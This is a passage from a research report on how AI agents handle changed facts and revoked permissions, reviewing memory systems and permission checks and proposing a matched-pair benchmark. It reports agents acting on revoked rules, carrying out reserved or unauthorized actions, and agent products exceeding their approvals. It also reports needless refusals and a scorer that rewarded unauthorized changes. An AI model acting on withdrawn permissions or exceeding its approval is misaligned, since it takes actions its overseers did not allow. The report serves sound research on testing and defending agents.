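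CUPMem did worst on open requests, scoring 32 and 43 percent, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 71 and 55 percent with no memory system. Evidently, a correct record doesn't guarantee that a weak model will use it when planning. The record helped more with a stronger model. When Xiong and colleagues ran CUPMem with Qwen3.5-122B on 60 episodes based on the harder conflicts, it scored 80.6 percent overall and 75 percent on open requests, compared with 33.3 and 45 percent for a simple baseline. It also used about two million tokens per episode, roughly nine times as many as the baseline.

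### Following the consequences of a change

Correcting one fact can leave other memories that depended on it unchanged. Suppose an assistant has noted that a user is free on Friday afternoon, concluded that a review at three o'clock is feasible, and prepared to schedule it. The user then mentions having a flight that afternoon. If the assistant corrects only its note about availability, it may still book the review.

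In 1979 Jon Doyle described a truth maintenance system, a program that stores the reasons for each belief and withdraws the belief when none of them holds. Such systems need someone to supply the reasons. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents StateGraph, which tries to recover them from conversations. StateGraph looks for pairs of memories that might be linked, for example because they concern the same event or the user said "since" or "so we can". A language model then assesses whether the second memory would still hold if the first were no longer true. If it would not, StateGraph records a strict dependency.

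When a fact changes, StateGraph follows the strict dependencies and retires each dependent memory unless it has independent support. If the dependency is weak, StateGraph marks the memory as uncertain. The same check for independent support separates worlds A and B in the permissions example.

Wang and colleagues wrote 50 test cases, 40 of which had consequences beyond the fact that changed. They scored each system with F1, which combines the share of affected memories the system found with the share of its findings that were correct. For consequences one step away, StateGraph scored 82.7 percent and their version of CUPMem scored 75.8 percent. For consequences three or more steps away, StateGraph scored 75.1 percent and CUPMem 49.1 percent. A model that received the full history without a memory system dropped from 72.5 to 42.6 percent.

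StateGraph's rate of wrongly retiring memories rose from 5.2 to 21 percent without the search for independent support, and to 19 percent without the test of whether one memory depended on another. A cruder record of dependencies would therefore make an agent discard many facts that were still true.

These results are preliminary. Only ten cases had consequences three or more steps away, and Wang and colleagues ran no significance tests and did not record how many runs each score combines. The same language model proposes and checks the dependencies, so it may repeat its own mistakes. On STALE, which wasn't designed to test long chains of consequences, StateGraph and CUPMem scored almost the same, at 52.0 and 51.7 percent.

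### Filtering out revoked memories

Some memory systems mark an outdated entry as invalid and keep it, which preserves the history for later investigation. The mark protects the agent only if the search uses it. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested five memory systems: Graphiti, Zep, mem0, langmem and cognee. The researchers stored an old rule that permitted a harmful action, such as releasing software with only one reviewer, and a replacement that forbade it. Nine models then had to choose between a safe and an unsafe action.

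None of the five systems enforced revocation in every case, but they failed in different ways. The clearest evidence about agents' actions comes from Graphiti with its default settings and mem0 with its default filter turned off. Both set-ups correctly marked the old rule as revoked but still returned it along with the new one, and agents took the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 trials (43 percent). Instructing the agents to disregard outdated facts reduced the rate only to 37 percent. When the search excluded entries marked as revoked, agents took the unsafe action in none of 1,620 trials.

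The instruction had little chance of working better than it did, because the agents saw the text of the two rules without their dates or status, and nothing else in the input identified the current rule. These trials, like the identical extracts that Choi and colleagues gave to GPT-5.6, therefore provide little evidence about whether a model can represent a revocation. The rate of unsafe actions ranged from 15 to 60 percent across the nine models and did not fall as the models' general capability increased.

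A filter also works only if something has marked the right entries. In a second test, Shen and colleagues supplied the change only in ordinary text and left each system to detect it. Mem0, langmem and cognee marked the old rule as revoked in none of the nine scenarios, while Graphiti marked it in four and Zep in six. Zep didn't pass its marks on to the application, so the application couldn't filter by them.

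Shen and colleagues then built a guard that also compares the retrieved facts and withholds the older of two that conflict. With mem0 it prevented every unsafe action, but with Zep it only reduced them from 364 to 315 in 810 trials. Across all the systems in this second test, it withheld 22 of 132 facts that were still current. An early version used the order of the search results to estimate which fact was older. With one system it withheld the current rule and kept the revoked one, which raised the rate of unsafe actions from zero to 100 percent. The final version keeps both facts and reports the conflict when it can't determine which is older.

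### How much of the gain comes from the record?

A system that keeps explicit state usually differs in other ways too, such as its prompt and how often it calls a model. Reddy and Challaram (2026), in *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory*, tried to separate these effects. In their main test, the memory holds numbered facts, some of which contradict each other, with higher numbers marking newer facts. GPT-4o mini always received the same ten retrieved facts for a given question, but the researchers varied how it reached an answer.

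| Method | Average accuracy | Accuracy with the longest memory |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers directly | 67.2% | 61% |
| The model lists the matching facts, then chooses the newest | 76.0% | 82% |
| The model lists the matching facts, then a program chooses the newest | 78.0% | 82% |

The complete pipeline gained 10.8 points, mostly by separating the search for relevant facts from the decision about which one to use. Making that decision with a fixed rule instead of the model accounted for only 2.0 of those points, and for none with the longest memory. When the list contained at least two candidates, the rule chose correctly 95.6 percent of the time and the model 89.8 percent. Reddy and Challaram therefore decline to conclude that language models can't track freshness. The direct method also used a different prompt and more random sampling, so the experiment doesn't show how much the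 list itself contributed.

The list is a small explicit record that the model writes for itself, so the result supports making the state explicit but gives little reason to take the decision away from the model.

The fixed rule also fails when the newest fact isn't the right answer. On 45 LongMemEval questions about updated information, the pipeline answered 26 correctly and the direct method 29, a difference well within chance. One of the questions that only the direct method got right was about the user's previous status, which a rule that always picks the newest entry can't provide. A similar rule led the third release agent to publish on Tuesday.

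TRACE, the filter that Xiong and colleagues designed for agents rejoining a team, also relies heavily on a model's judgment. It checks dates, sources and authorization, and uses a model to decide whether anything that happened during the agent's absence undermines an old memory. On the harder STALE conflicts, the full system raised Qwen3.5-122B's accuracy from 28.3 to 52.3 percent. Without the model's judgment about undermined memories, accuracy was 26.5 percent, so the other parts of the system, though they mattered, produced no gain by themselves. On a different benchmark, where the updates were explicit, TRACE gave no consistent advantage over ordinary storage.

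Sun and He give fixed checks a larger role. Their system inspects a draft answer for outdated assumptions. A model proposes a change, such as a move from Seattle to Austin, and quotes evidence for the old and new values. Ordinary code then confirms that each quotation comes from a single dated entry and that the evidence for the new value is later. The version with this step gained five points on STALE. Most of the gain seems to come from the step, because a control system with the same evidence and the same number of model calls gained only 0.6 points. But the code checks only sources and dates, so the model must still judge whether moving to Austin makes the Seattle memory outdated. The system gave no gain on a harder set of cases.

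### Checking permission when the action takes effect

Nobody keeps an official register of whether a user still cycles to work, so an assistant has to infer it. An owner can keep an authoritative record of permissions, however, and Santos-Grueiro proposes checking it at the moment when a change becomes permanent. Under this scheme, called commit-time authorization, a service makes a change only if it has at least one complete justification. The justification must include:

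- an approval that is still in force;
- current versions of the facts on which the approval depended;
- completion of any steps that had to come first;
- an exact match between the requested change and the approved one;
- confirmation that nobody has cancelled this line of work.

Each piece of evidence carries an identifier for the justification it belongs to, so a system can't combine evidence from two different approvals, as in the earlier support-ticket example. The service performs the check and the change as one indivisible operation, so the owner can't withdraw the approval between them.

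Weaker checks leave such gaps. In one set of tests, an approval service and a ticket service kept separate records, and the owner withdrew approval while the ticket stayed the same. Checking the ticket's version let the change through every time. Checking with the approval service first stopped the change if the owner had already withdrawn approval, but not if the owner withdrew it just after the check. Commit-time authorization stopped the change in both cases, and still allowed a change that a second approval covered. The design of each check determines the outcome of these tests, so they show which gaps exist but not how often a real system would encounter them.

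A service that performs all the same checks itself is equally safe, so the benefit doesn't depend on Santos-Grueiro's particular software. The software took less than a millisecond longer on average than a more direct implementation, for an operation that took about 50 milliseconds.

When two services hold the records, they can't perform a single indivisible operation, so the approval service issues a reservation that the other service can use once before it expires. A withdrawal during that window may come too late to stop the action. Shortening the window reduces this risk but can make valid actions fail. In a desktop test with 16 workers changing separate records, almost none finished within a 100-millisecond window, while all finished within ten seconds.

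The record also has to be detailed enough to show what an approval covers. Santos-Grueiro examined 17 published security advisories for three agent products, in which a product went beyond what its user or operator had approved. In five of them, something had changed after the approval, such as the contents of an approved script. In the other 12, nothing had changed, but the approval had never covered what the product did. A status field marked "approved" would have been accurate in those 12 cases but would not have prevented the problem.

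Mathematical proofs show that the scheme never permits a change without a complete justification, but they assume that the permission rules list every relevant fact and that every change passes through the check. The guarantee doesn't cover an agent that can reach the same database by another route, or information that an agent has already disclosed.

### When the check blocks the right action

Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Deny Without Disabling*, measured whether agents still completed the actions that the current permission required, because a gate that refuses everything would never allow an unauthorized effect. In one experiment, a permission changed after a team of agents had read it. In half of the 240 runs, it changed from forbidding an action to requiring it, and in the other half, from requiring the action to forbidding it.

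| How the team handled the change | Wrong actions | Required actions completed |
|---|---|---|
| Used the permission it had read earlier | 120 of 240 | 0 of 120 |
| Read the current permission again | 1 of 240 | 120 of 120 |
| Read it again, then passed through a version check | 0 of 240 | 83 of 120 |

The version check removed the last wrong action but blocked 37 required ones. Without the check, the agents completed all 120 after rereading the permission, so they were evidently able to choose the right action. The check probably blocked required actions because it also demanded correct information about the version and origin of each proposal, which only 170 of the 240 proposals had. In a related experiment, agents recorded the origin of their information completely in 69 percent of runs, while a program that recorded it automatically did so in all of them. It therefore seems better for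 the surrounding system to supply these details than to block a permitted action because the agent copied them incorrectly.

Blocking an outdated action also doesn't produce a valid replacement. In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues submitted proposals based on the old permission. The gate stopped all the wrong ones, but the agents completed none of the 120 required actions. They still completed none after the system explained the mismatch and let them retry once. When they reread the current permission before proposing an action, they completed all 120.

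Permission rules can also be too broad. In some of Santos-Grueiro's tests, an approval applied to a specific version of an entire support ticket. If someone edited a field unrelated to the approved change, the approval no longer matched, and the service refused the agent's request. The refusal followed the rule, but an owner might well have wanted the approved change to go ahead.

### Will general learning replace hand-built records?

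In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton argues that building human knowledge into AI systems helps at first, but general methods that use more computation eventually do better. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, where researchers spent years encoding what they knew before larger-scale search or learning overtook their work. On this view, CUPMem's slots and StateGraph's dependencies may be temporary aids for models that can't yet do the same work without them.

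Some of the results above fit that view. Replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-4o in Reddy and Challaram's pipeline raised average accuracy from 78.0 to 94.8 percent, a larger gain than the pipeline itself had given the smaller model. For questions that combined several facts, they also tried dividing the work into separate steps. This helped o4-mini, a reasoning model, only when it couldn't manage the whole problem. Its accuracy fell from 80 to 52 percent with a short memory and rose from 14 to 42 percent with a longer one.

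In Xiong and colleagues' results on the harder STALE conflicts, better models and better support also both helped, and neither made the other unnecessary. Gemini 3 Flash scored 70.3 percent without the TRACE filter, well above the 52.3 and 54.4 percent that Qwen and DeepSeek reached with it, but the filter still raised Gemini's score to 88.8 percent. CUPMem's large gain over a plain model came with GPT-4o mini, which dates from 2024, so the same record may add less to a current model.

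In their survey of persistent agents, Ding and colleagues focus on what stored information allows an agent to do, and argue that a bigger context and better retrieval are not enough. A saved credential, for example, can give an agent access long after the user meant that access to end. An agent might remember the credential perfectly and still be unsafe if nothing limits the credential's use, records where it came from or allows someone to undo the results. They call for explicit rules about which information may persist, which may lead to action and how people can revoke it. They also find that research has focused much more on accumulating and retrieving information than on governing it or giving it up.

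This argument is strongest for permissions, because a permission depends on the current decision of the person who grants it. The manager decides whether the release agent may publish, and can change that decision at any time. The agent can't learn from training what the manager decided five minutes ago, so it has to read the decision or be told about it. Sutton's examples don't conflict with this. Learning and search replaced human advice about how to play chess, but a chess program still has to receive its opponent's moves.

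The argument is weaker for facts that no authoritative system records. A person who breaks a leg doesn't update a database entry for commuting, so someone or something has to infer that the injury affects their commute. CUPMem and StateGraph already use language models for that inference. A more capable model might make their extra components unnecessary by inferring such changes directly from the conversation, if it still has access to the conversation or has kept adequate notes.

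An agent with a perfect permission record still has to know when to read it and what follows from it. The coding agents that never checked their approval before trying to publish had a working status command. Agents also need judgment when a service refuses an action. In 42 of the runs that Santos-Grueiro protected with a commit-time check, the agent still had an authorized way to complete its task after the change, such as preparing it again for the new version. GPT-5.6 Sol found such a way in 30 of the 42 runs, Claude Fable 5 in 29, Gemma in 27, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 16 and Qwen2.5-7B in nine. Anthropic's misuse filter stopped 13 of Fable's runs. The service enforced the same rules for all five models, so the permission check can't explain those differences.

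Someone also has to enter each withdrawal in the record. If the manager writes "everything I approved yesterday is off" in a chat and nobody updates the approval system, a commit-time check will find Monday's approval still in force and let the agent publish. An agent that reads and understands the message could stop or ask the manager to update the record.

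## What would settle the question, and how could an agent benchmark measure it?

Suppose the release agent reads "everything I approved yesterday is off" and stops publishing. It may have changed an entry in a standing record, reread the whole log when the next request arrived, or just followed the latest message. It may also turn down most requests anyway. These explanations predict different mistakes later on, so settling the dispute requires testing for those mistakes.

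### Four hypotheses and their predictions

An agent might deal with permissions and changing facts in four ways:

- It keeps a current status, in its notes or activations, and updates it as each event arrives.
- It recomputes the status from the transcript whenever a request depends on it.
- It uses a shortcut, such as acting on the last message that mentions the permission.
- It doesn't track status at all, and publishes whenever someone asks.

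The table shows what each kind of agent would do in six tests. Unless otherwise noted, someone has just asked the agent to publish to production.

| Test | Keeps a status | Recomputes it | Follows the last mention | Doesn't track it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The manager revokes the approval, then renews it | Publishes | Publishes | Publishes, unless someone then quotes the withdrawal | Publishes |
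| The manager revokes the approval for the test server only | Publishes | Publishes | Refuses | Publishes |
| Two histories have equal permissions now but different futures | Right in both, if the status includes who granted what | Right in both | Same answer in both | Same answer in both |
| The program deletes the transcript after the agent writes notes | Still right | Fails, unless the notes preserve the relevant messages | Follows the last mention in its notes | No change |
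| Time passes and nothing happens | Checks more as the approval ages, if the status includes a date | Checks more, if the messages have dates | No change | No change |
| Researchers alter the internal status signal before the request arrives | Behaviour changes | No change | No change | No change |

All four agents publish in the first test, so it is informative only when compared with a matched history in which the manager never renews the approval. The agent that doesn't track status publishes in both. Detecting the agent that follows the last mention requires a test in which a colleague quotes an old message after the renewal. A model that marks "publish" as removed everywhere, as CodeLlama did with objects, would also fail the first two tests because it would wrongly refuse to publish.

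The third test has a right answer only if the instructions state what happens to permissions that someone has passed on. IBM's System R and PostgreSQL, for example, treat them differently.

### Keeping a record or rereading the log

While the full transcript is visible, no test of behaviour can separate an agent that keeps a status from one that recomputes it. Suppose the first agent updates its status $s$ after each event $e$ by a rule $u$, and the second applies a function $F$ to the whole log when someone asks:

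$$s_t = u(s_{t-1}, e_t), \qquad s_T = F(e_1, \dots, e_T).$$

Applying $u$ to every event in turn is a function of the whole log. If $F$ is that function, the two agents reach the same status and take the same action after every possible history, and they differ only in when they compute the status.

A benchmark could delete the transcript and test whether the agent still treats revoked permissions as revoked and outdated information as outdated. An agent that usually rereads its log might write excellent notes once it is told that the log will disappear. Success after such a warning therefore shows that the agent can keep track of a status when it has to, while success without one is better evidence that it does so routinely. Failure doesn't prove that the agent had no status before the deletion, because a status held only in a transformer's activations would normally disappear with the transcript.

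Researchers can test the agent with the transcript still in place by shifting the status signal towards "live" at the words between the withdrawal and the next request. If the agent then publishes, it was already carrying a status before the request. If the edit works only after the request, the agent probably worked out the status at that point. A failed early edit is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the model might hold several copies of the status or correct the altered one by rereading the withdrawal. Researchers should therefore also block attention to the withdrawal message once the request arrives. If the agent still refuses, it must have carried the information forward elsewhere in its activations.

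These internal tests need access to the model's activations. Companies that sell access to closed models generally return text, not activations, so outside researchers can delete the transcript but can't alter a status signal inside the model. Even after they delete the transcript, the agent may still have a record they can't read if the program sends back encrypted reasoning from earlier turns or uses a conversation that the provider has stored. Models with downloadable weights avoid these problems, and Dong and colleagues have already probed some very large ones. But a result from an open model is only indirect evidence about a closed model that behaves similarly.

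### A benchmark based on the release agent

The proposed benchmark would give an agent the release task from the beginning of this report, with several people, a test server and a production server. The agent reads the approval, edits and tests some code, and then receives a request to publish. Its instructions always include this sentence: "Publish only if a valid approval covers this version and this server at the time of publication."

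Each condition has 100 matched pairs of histories, with 25 pairs of each of four kinds:

- After a withdrawal, the manager renews the approval in one history but not in the other.
- The manager withdraws the approval for the test server in one history and for production in the other.
- The agent has a second, independent approval in one history, while in the other both approvals depend on the same person.
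- A new software version appears, and the approval covers it in one history but not in the other.

The agent should publish in exactly one history of each pair. Every pair runs in three conditions. In the silent condition, the agent gets no message about the latest change but can discover it by reopening the approval page. In the notice condition, it gets a factual message in both histories, so the arrival of a message doesn't reveal the answer. In the status condition, it gets no message but has a tool that reports current permissions.

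A related experiment shows why pairs are particularly useful in the silent condition. *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 open-weight models an ambiguous reply after an operation such as a booking. The operation had taken effect in one hidden world but not in the other. Agents completed the task in 67 of 180 episodes in the first world and 14 of 180 in the second, compared with 70 of 180 when the reply was clear. An agent that assumes success does well only in the first world. In 235 of the 310 episodes where the ambiguous reply appeared, agents did not successfully check the result or retry the operation.

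The benchmark should also include some silent pairs in which the agent has no way to discover the change, so its input is identical in both histories. If it publishes with probability $p$ each time, it gets the pair right with probability $p(1-p)$, which is at most 25 percent. An average clearly above that would mean the test leaks the answer.

The timing and wording of the change also matter. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a program changed a value in the underlying database after an agent had seen it. In one task, a clinic session moved to another location before the agent booked it. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in none of 16 cases when it saw nothing further, in 2 of 16 when it got a reminder and a link to the original record, and in 15 of 16 when it saw the new location. In an insurance task, it succeeded in all ten cases without any reminder. The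 insurance instructions referred to the limit in force at approval, while the clinic instructions had no similar wording. That may explain part of the difference, although the tasks differ in other ways, and it is a good reason to use identical instructions throughout a benchmark.

Before testing any model, Kadu and colleagues ran simple scripts to confirm that each task was solvable and that scripts with a known weakness would fail. Researchers could do the same here, with one script for each of the four hypotheses. If the script that follows the last mention gets a pair right, the pair needs another old message at the end.

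A separate set of episodes should test time alone. The approval is 15 minutes, 26 hours or a month old, nothing else has happened, and the researchers record how often the agent checks the approval. The clock has to follow a script, because otherwise a model's speed can affect its score. In *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of tasks on a simulated phone, time passes while a model generates its answer. GPT-5 with high reasoning solved none of the tasks with deadlines, but it solved 34.4 percent when generating an answer took no simulated time.

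### Separating scale, training and outside records

The benchmark needs models of at least three sizes from the same family, trained on the same data in the same way. Each size should come in three versions: one with no further training, one trained on tasks in which nothing changes, and one trained on an equal number of tasks with withdrawn permissions and updated information. The second version is a control, because practice with tools could improve performance without teaching the model anything about changes.

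In *DynaWeave*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment close to this design. They trained Qwen3.5 models with two, four and nine billion parameters on the same 2,095 demonstrations of tasks that changed partway through. The table shows the models' results on other benchmarks before and after this training. CostBench tests planning under changing costs, and ToolMaze tests recovery from faulty tools.

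| Model | Gaia2, overall | Gaia2, adapting to changes | CostBench, tasks completed | ToolMaze, composite score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 0.4 → 1.3 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 3.0% → 70.3% | 18.5 → 23.5 |
| 4 billion | 3.3 → 5.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 72.4% → 90.8% | 26.3 → 30.0 |
| 9 billion | 4.6 → 8.5 | 0.0 → 2.1 | 86.8% → 92.4% | 30.6 → 32.3 |

Size and training both helped, and on CostBench the trained four-billion-parameter model beat the untrained nine-billion-parameter one. But after training, the smallest model's success on ToolMaze rose by about ten points both with and without faulty tools, so part of the gain probably came from general practice with tools. Training made almost no difference on the Gaia2 tasks that most directly test adaptation.

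One comparison suggests that the content of the training also mattered. Yang and colleagues trained the four-billion-parameter model separately on two sets of 1,048 demonstrations. The mixed set included changes to the environment, such as a resource becoming unavailable, and the other set left them out. With faulty tools, the model's success rate was 24.1 percent after training on the mixed set and 19.1 percent after training on the other. Without faults, the rates hardly differed. The underlying tasks also varied between the sets, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled.

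Every version of the model would run in two set-ups. In the plain one, it works from its transcript or its own notes. In the other, a program also maintains status fields that list each grant, who made it, what it covers and whether it is still in force. The plain set-up gets irrelevant records to keep the inputs equally long. A gate that blocks invalid actions should run separately, because it would change which actions are carried out without changing what the model decides.

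The comparison between the two set-ups measures different things depending on whether the agent receives notices. When it does, both set-ups contain the same news, so any advantage of the status fields comes from having the information organised and kept up to date. In the silent condition, the fields also supply news that the agent would otherwise have to look for. If the agent could not have found that news, the fields are bound to help, and that result shouldn't count as evidence against learning.

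The researchers should decide before the experiment how they will interpret the results:

- Scale would gain support if, without targeted training, pair accuracy in the plain set-up rose steeply with size, for example from 40 to 70 to 95 percent, until the status fields added almost nothing. This would have to hold after the program deletes the transcript.
- Targeted training would gain support if larger models without it still fell well short, while models trained on changes closed most of the gap, including on kinds of change missing from their training. Models trained on unchanging tasks would have to improve much less.
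- Outside records would gain support if status fields still made a large difference for the largest model after targeted training, in cases where the agent had received the news or could have found it.

The answer might differ between tests. Scale alone could be enough for an agent to replace an outdated version number, while it might still need status fields to track permissions that people pass on. The benchmark should report results for each kind of pair separately, because a single total would hide this difference.

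Counting whether the transcript is kept or deleted, this design has 12 combinations of conditions, or 2,400 episodes per model. Nine models would need 21,600 episodes. That is feasible, since MasDrift, a benchmark of unauthorized actions by teams of agents, used 90,000.

### Scoring 100 pairs

A hundred pairs make 200 episodes, and the agent should publish in 100 of them and refuse in the other 100. An agent that always refuses is right in 50 percent of episodes but never gets both halves of a pair right, so its pair accuracy is zero. If an agent is right in a share $a$ of episodes, where $a$ is at least one half, its pair accuracy is between $2a - 1$ and $a$. An agent that is right in 80 percent of episodes could therefore have a pair accuracy anywhere from 60 to 80 percent.

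The benchmark should also count attempts without permission, unauthorized effects, needless refusals and unnecessary checks, because pair accuracy alone doesn't show which mistakes an agent makes. The table shows these scores for four simple agents. We assume each agent already has complete and current information, so every check is unnecessary.

| Agent | Attempts without permission | Unauthorized effects | Needless refusals | Unnecessary checks | Episodes right | Pairs right |
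|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always refuses | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
| Always publishes | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
| Always publishes, behind a perfect gate | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
| Checks every time, then decides correctly | 0 | 0 | 0 | 200 | 100% | 100% |

The scores in the last two columns are based on what the agent tried to do. If they were based only on the final state of the servers, the agent behind the gate would get every pair right even though it ignores permissions.

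In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) recommend distinguishing between blocked attempts, completed violations and permitted plans that a system wrongly rejects. They also argue that a benchmark should define what an agent may do without prescribing how to do it. If an agent's approval to publish to production ends but it has a separate approval for a staging server, publishing to staging should count as correct. Researchers should also run the same episodes without any change to permissions or information, so that they can tell a needless refusal from a lack of skill.

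Researchers disagree about how to treat checks. Froger and colleagues don't penalise agents for reading, and Kadu and colleagues record return visits to a source without scoring them. ReScopeBench, another recent benchmark, gives agents limited budgets, so repeated lookups leave less for the task itself. For permissions, a sensible approach is to count checks separately and call one unnecessary only when the resources it uses outweigh the expected loss it could prevent, as in the earlier calculation for an ageing approval.

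### What existing benchmarks cover

ReScopeBench comes closest to testing whether agents revise their notes. In *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models 352 tasks in 18 simulated environments and made 26 unannounced changes, some of them to permissions. Each task began with a new conversation, but agents could keep notes and search their earlier records. Keeping these notes and records raised GPT-6 Astra's average task score from 25.9 to 77.5.

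The agents were slow to update their notes. After the first task that a change affected, no model had recorded more than 38 percent of the necessary updates, and GPT-6 Astra had recorded 29 percent. Huang and colleagues also examined 487 cases in which a model's notes had been correct before the change. Over the first four affected tasks, the share of replacement information in the notes rose from 21 to 65 percent, while about 90 percent of the still-valid information survived. So agents rarely lost valid information when they revised their notes, but often left outdated information in place. Some of the delay was unavoidable, because early tasks did not always reveal everything that had changed.

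The same experiment illustrates why comparing model sizes requires models trained in the same way. Qwen3.8-27B recorded 29 percent of the updates after the first affected task, while two Qwen3.5 models with 9 and 35 billion parameters recorded less than 2 percent. The newer model outperformed a larger, older one, so something other than total size was responsible for the difference.

Two smaller tests cover parts of the problem. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026) describes 40 tasks in which a program changes a source after the agent has read it, leaving the outdated text in the transcript. *AdaExploreBench* (2026) removes an agent's earlier actions and reasoning from its context while a hidden rule may change. But its instructions say that a drop in the score may mean the rule has changed, which gives the agent a strong hint to look for a change.

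Gaia2 has 1,120 scenarios in which messages arrive and calendars change while the agent works. *ARE* (2025), which describes Gaia2's platform, contrasts the benchmark with VendingBench, where time moves only when the agent acts. On the tasks that require adapting to events, GPT-5 scored 40.4 percent, and Yang and colleagues later reported 55.0 percent for GPT-5.5. Many of these tasks include a warning about a possible change. In one, the user asks the agent to update an appointment if a friend suggests another time. The tasks test whether the agent acts on new information, but not whether it notices that a permission has ended.

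*MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests permissions directly, with 600 office tasks in which the user reserves certain actions. For example, an agent may prepare payments but not issue them. Averaged over five models, single agents carried out a reserved action in 0.4 percent of tasks, compared with 11.7 percent when a supervising agent passed work down to others.

MasDrift also records whether the user's restriction was still intact when it reached the agent doing the work. In teams made up entirely of GPT-5.6 Sol agents, it was missing or weaker in 44.7 percent of runs, yet these teams had the lowest rate of unauthorized actions. When Sol supervised the smaller GPT-5.4 Nano, the restriction was lost about as often, but the rate of unauthorized actions in teams with supervisors rose from 1.0 to 24.9 percent. Good behaviour can therefore hide the loss of a permission record until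 a different model has to act on it. (A language model judged whether the restriction survived, and it agreed with human labels 91 percent of the time.)

Permissions in MasDrift never change during a task, which also limits what its results show about defences. Comparing every action with the user's original request reduced unauthorized actions with little loss of completed work. The same defence could cause harm when a permission is revoked, because comparing Tuesday's action with Monday's request would let the release agent publish.

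*MemConflict* (Tao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests memory for facts in long conversations. It includes true updates, false contradictions that should not replace a stable fact, and preferences that apply only in some circumstances. A system that always trusts the latest statement will fail on the false contradictions. Of the ten earlier memory benchmarks the paper compares, nine cover only true updates and one covers no conflicts. MemConflict scores both the answer and the search for the supporting memory, and the six memory systems tested often did well on one and badly on the other.

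The next table compares these benchmarks with the tests proposed above. It includes Choi and colleagues' permission tests and Santos-Grueiro's service tasks from earlier sections.

| Benchmark | Closest match | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| ReScopeBench, Huang and colleagues | Silent changes, with an audit of the agent's notes | Matched pairs, time alone, internal signals |
| AGIBenchmark, Zhu and colleagues | Explicit corrections, and two hidden worlds behind one reply | Revocation, notes alone, time alone, internal signals |
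| EnvOS, Kadu and colleagues | A value that changes after the agent has seen it | Revocation, time alone, internal signals |
| Gaia2, Froger and colleagues | Outside events and deadlines | Revocation, notes alone, internal signals |
| MasDrift, Xu and colleagues | Attempts and effects counted separately | Any change of permission, time alone, internal signals |
| MemConflict, Tao and colleagues | Updates, false contradictions and conditional facts | Permissions, lasting actions, internal signals |
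| ResidualAuth, Choi and colleagues | Equal permissions with different futures, and notes alone | Unannounced ageing, internal signals |
| Service tasks, Santos-Grueiro | Silent, notice and status-tool conditions | Equal permissions with different futures, notes alone, internal signals |

Researchers have already built most of the behavioural parts of such a test, but in separate benchmarks with different models and tasks. Nobody appears to have combined them with an intervention on an acting agent's permission status.

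### What could make the results misleading

Episodes written from templates can contain clues that have nothing to do with permissions. If every history that ends in a refusal contains the word "instead", a model can learn to refuse whenever it sees that word. Researchers should train a simple text classifier on the episodes and run the scripted agents on them, then rewrite any pair that the classifier or a scripted agent solves without tracking the status. Randomizing names and dates is not enough, because the order of events may still reveal the answer. Each kind of pair needs several templates, with withdrawals near the beginning, middle and end, and some templates should appear only in the final test.

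Developers may also train on the benchmark. Froger et al. and Kadu et al. both present their environments as suitable for training agents with reinforcement learning. This is legitimate, but a high score afterwards may mean only that the model has learned that kind of episode. To test for more general learning, researchers could train a model on withdrawn publishing approvals and test it on expired access to medical records, with new wording and tools. The final test should remain private. Its scorer must also check permissions, unlike the τ-bench scorer that gave full marks for unauthorized changes.

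Grading can also fail. Kadu and colleagues tested their checks on 39 deliberately corrupted records from an outside source. The checks caught 25 and missed 14, while simple log checks caught only four. Huang and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to judge the models' notes, although it was one of the models being compared. For permissions, a benchmark can avoid that problem by using a program to replay later revocations against the notes.

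Many of these studies have small samples. In the insurance task used by Kadu and colleagues, showing Gemini 3.1 Pro the current limit raised its successes from zero to five out of ten. All five differences were in the same direction, but the two-sided probability of that happening by chance is $2 \times (1/2)^5$, or about 6 percent. Getting below 5 percent would take at least six such differences.

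Running each task only once also adds noise. When Zhu and colleagues gave agents outdated information and then corrected it, 52 of 360 model-task combinations went from success to failure, but 20 went from failure to success. They ran each combination once per condition, so some of these changes probably reflect ordinary variation between runs.

Even with 100 pairs, a pair accuracy of 80 percent has a 95 percent margin of error of about eight points either way. If an agent causes no unauthorized effects in 100 episodes where it should refuse, its true rate of causing them could still be as high as about 3 percent. These figures assume that the pairs are independent, but 25 pairs from one template are not, because they can share the same flaw. Adding templates would therefore reduce the uncertainty more than adding new names to existing templates.
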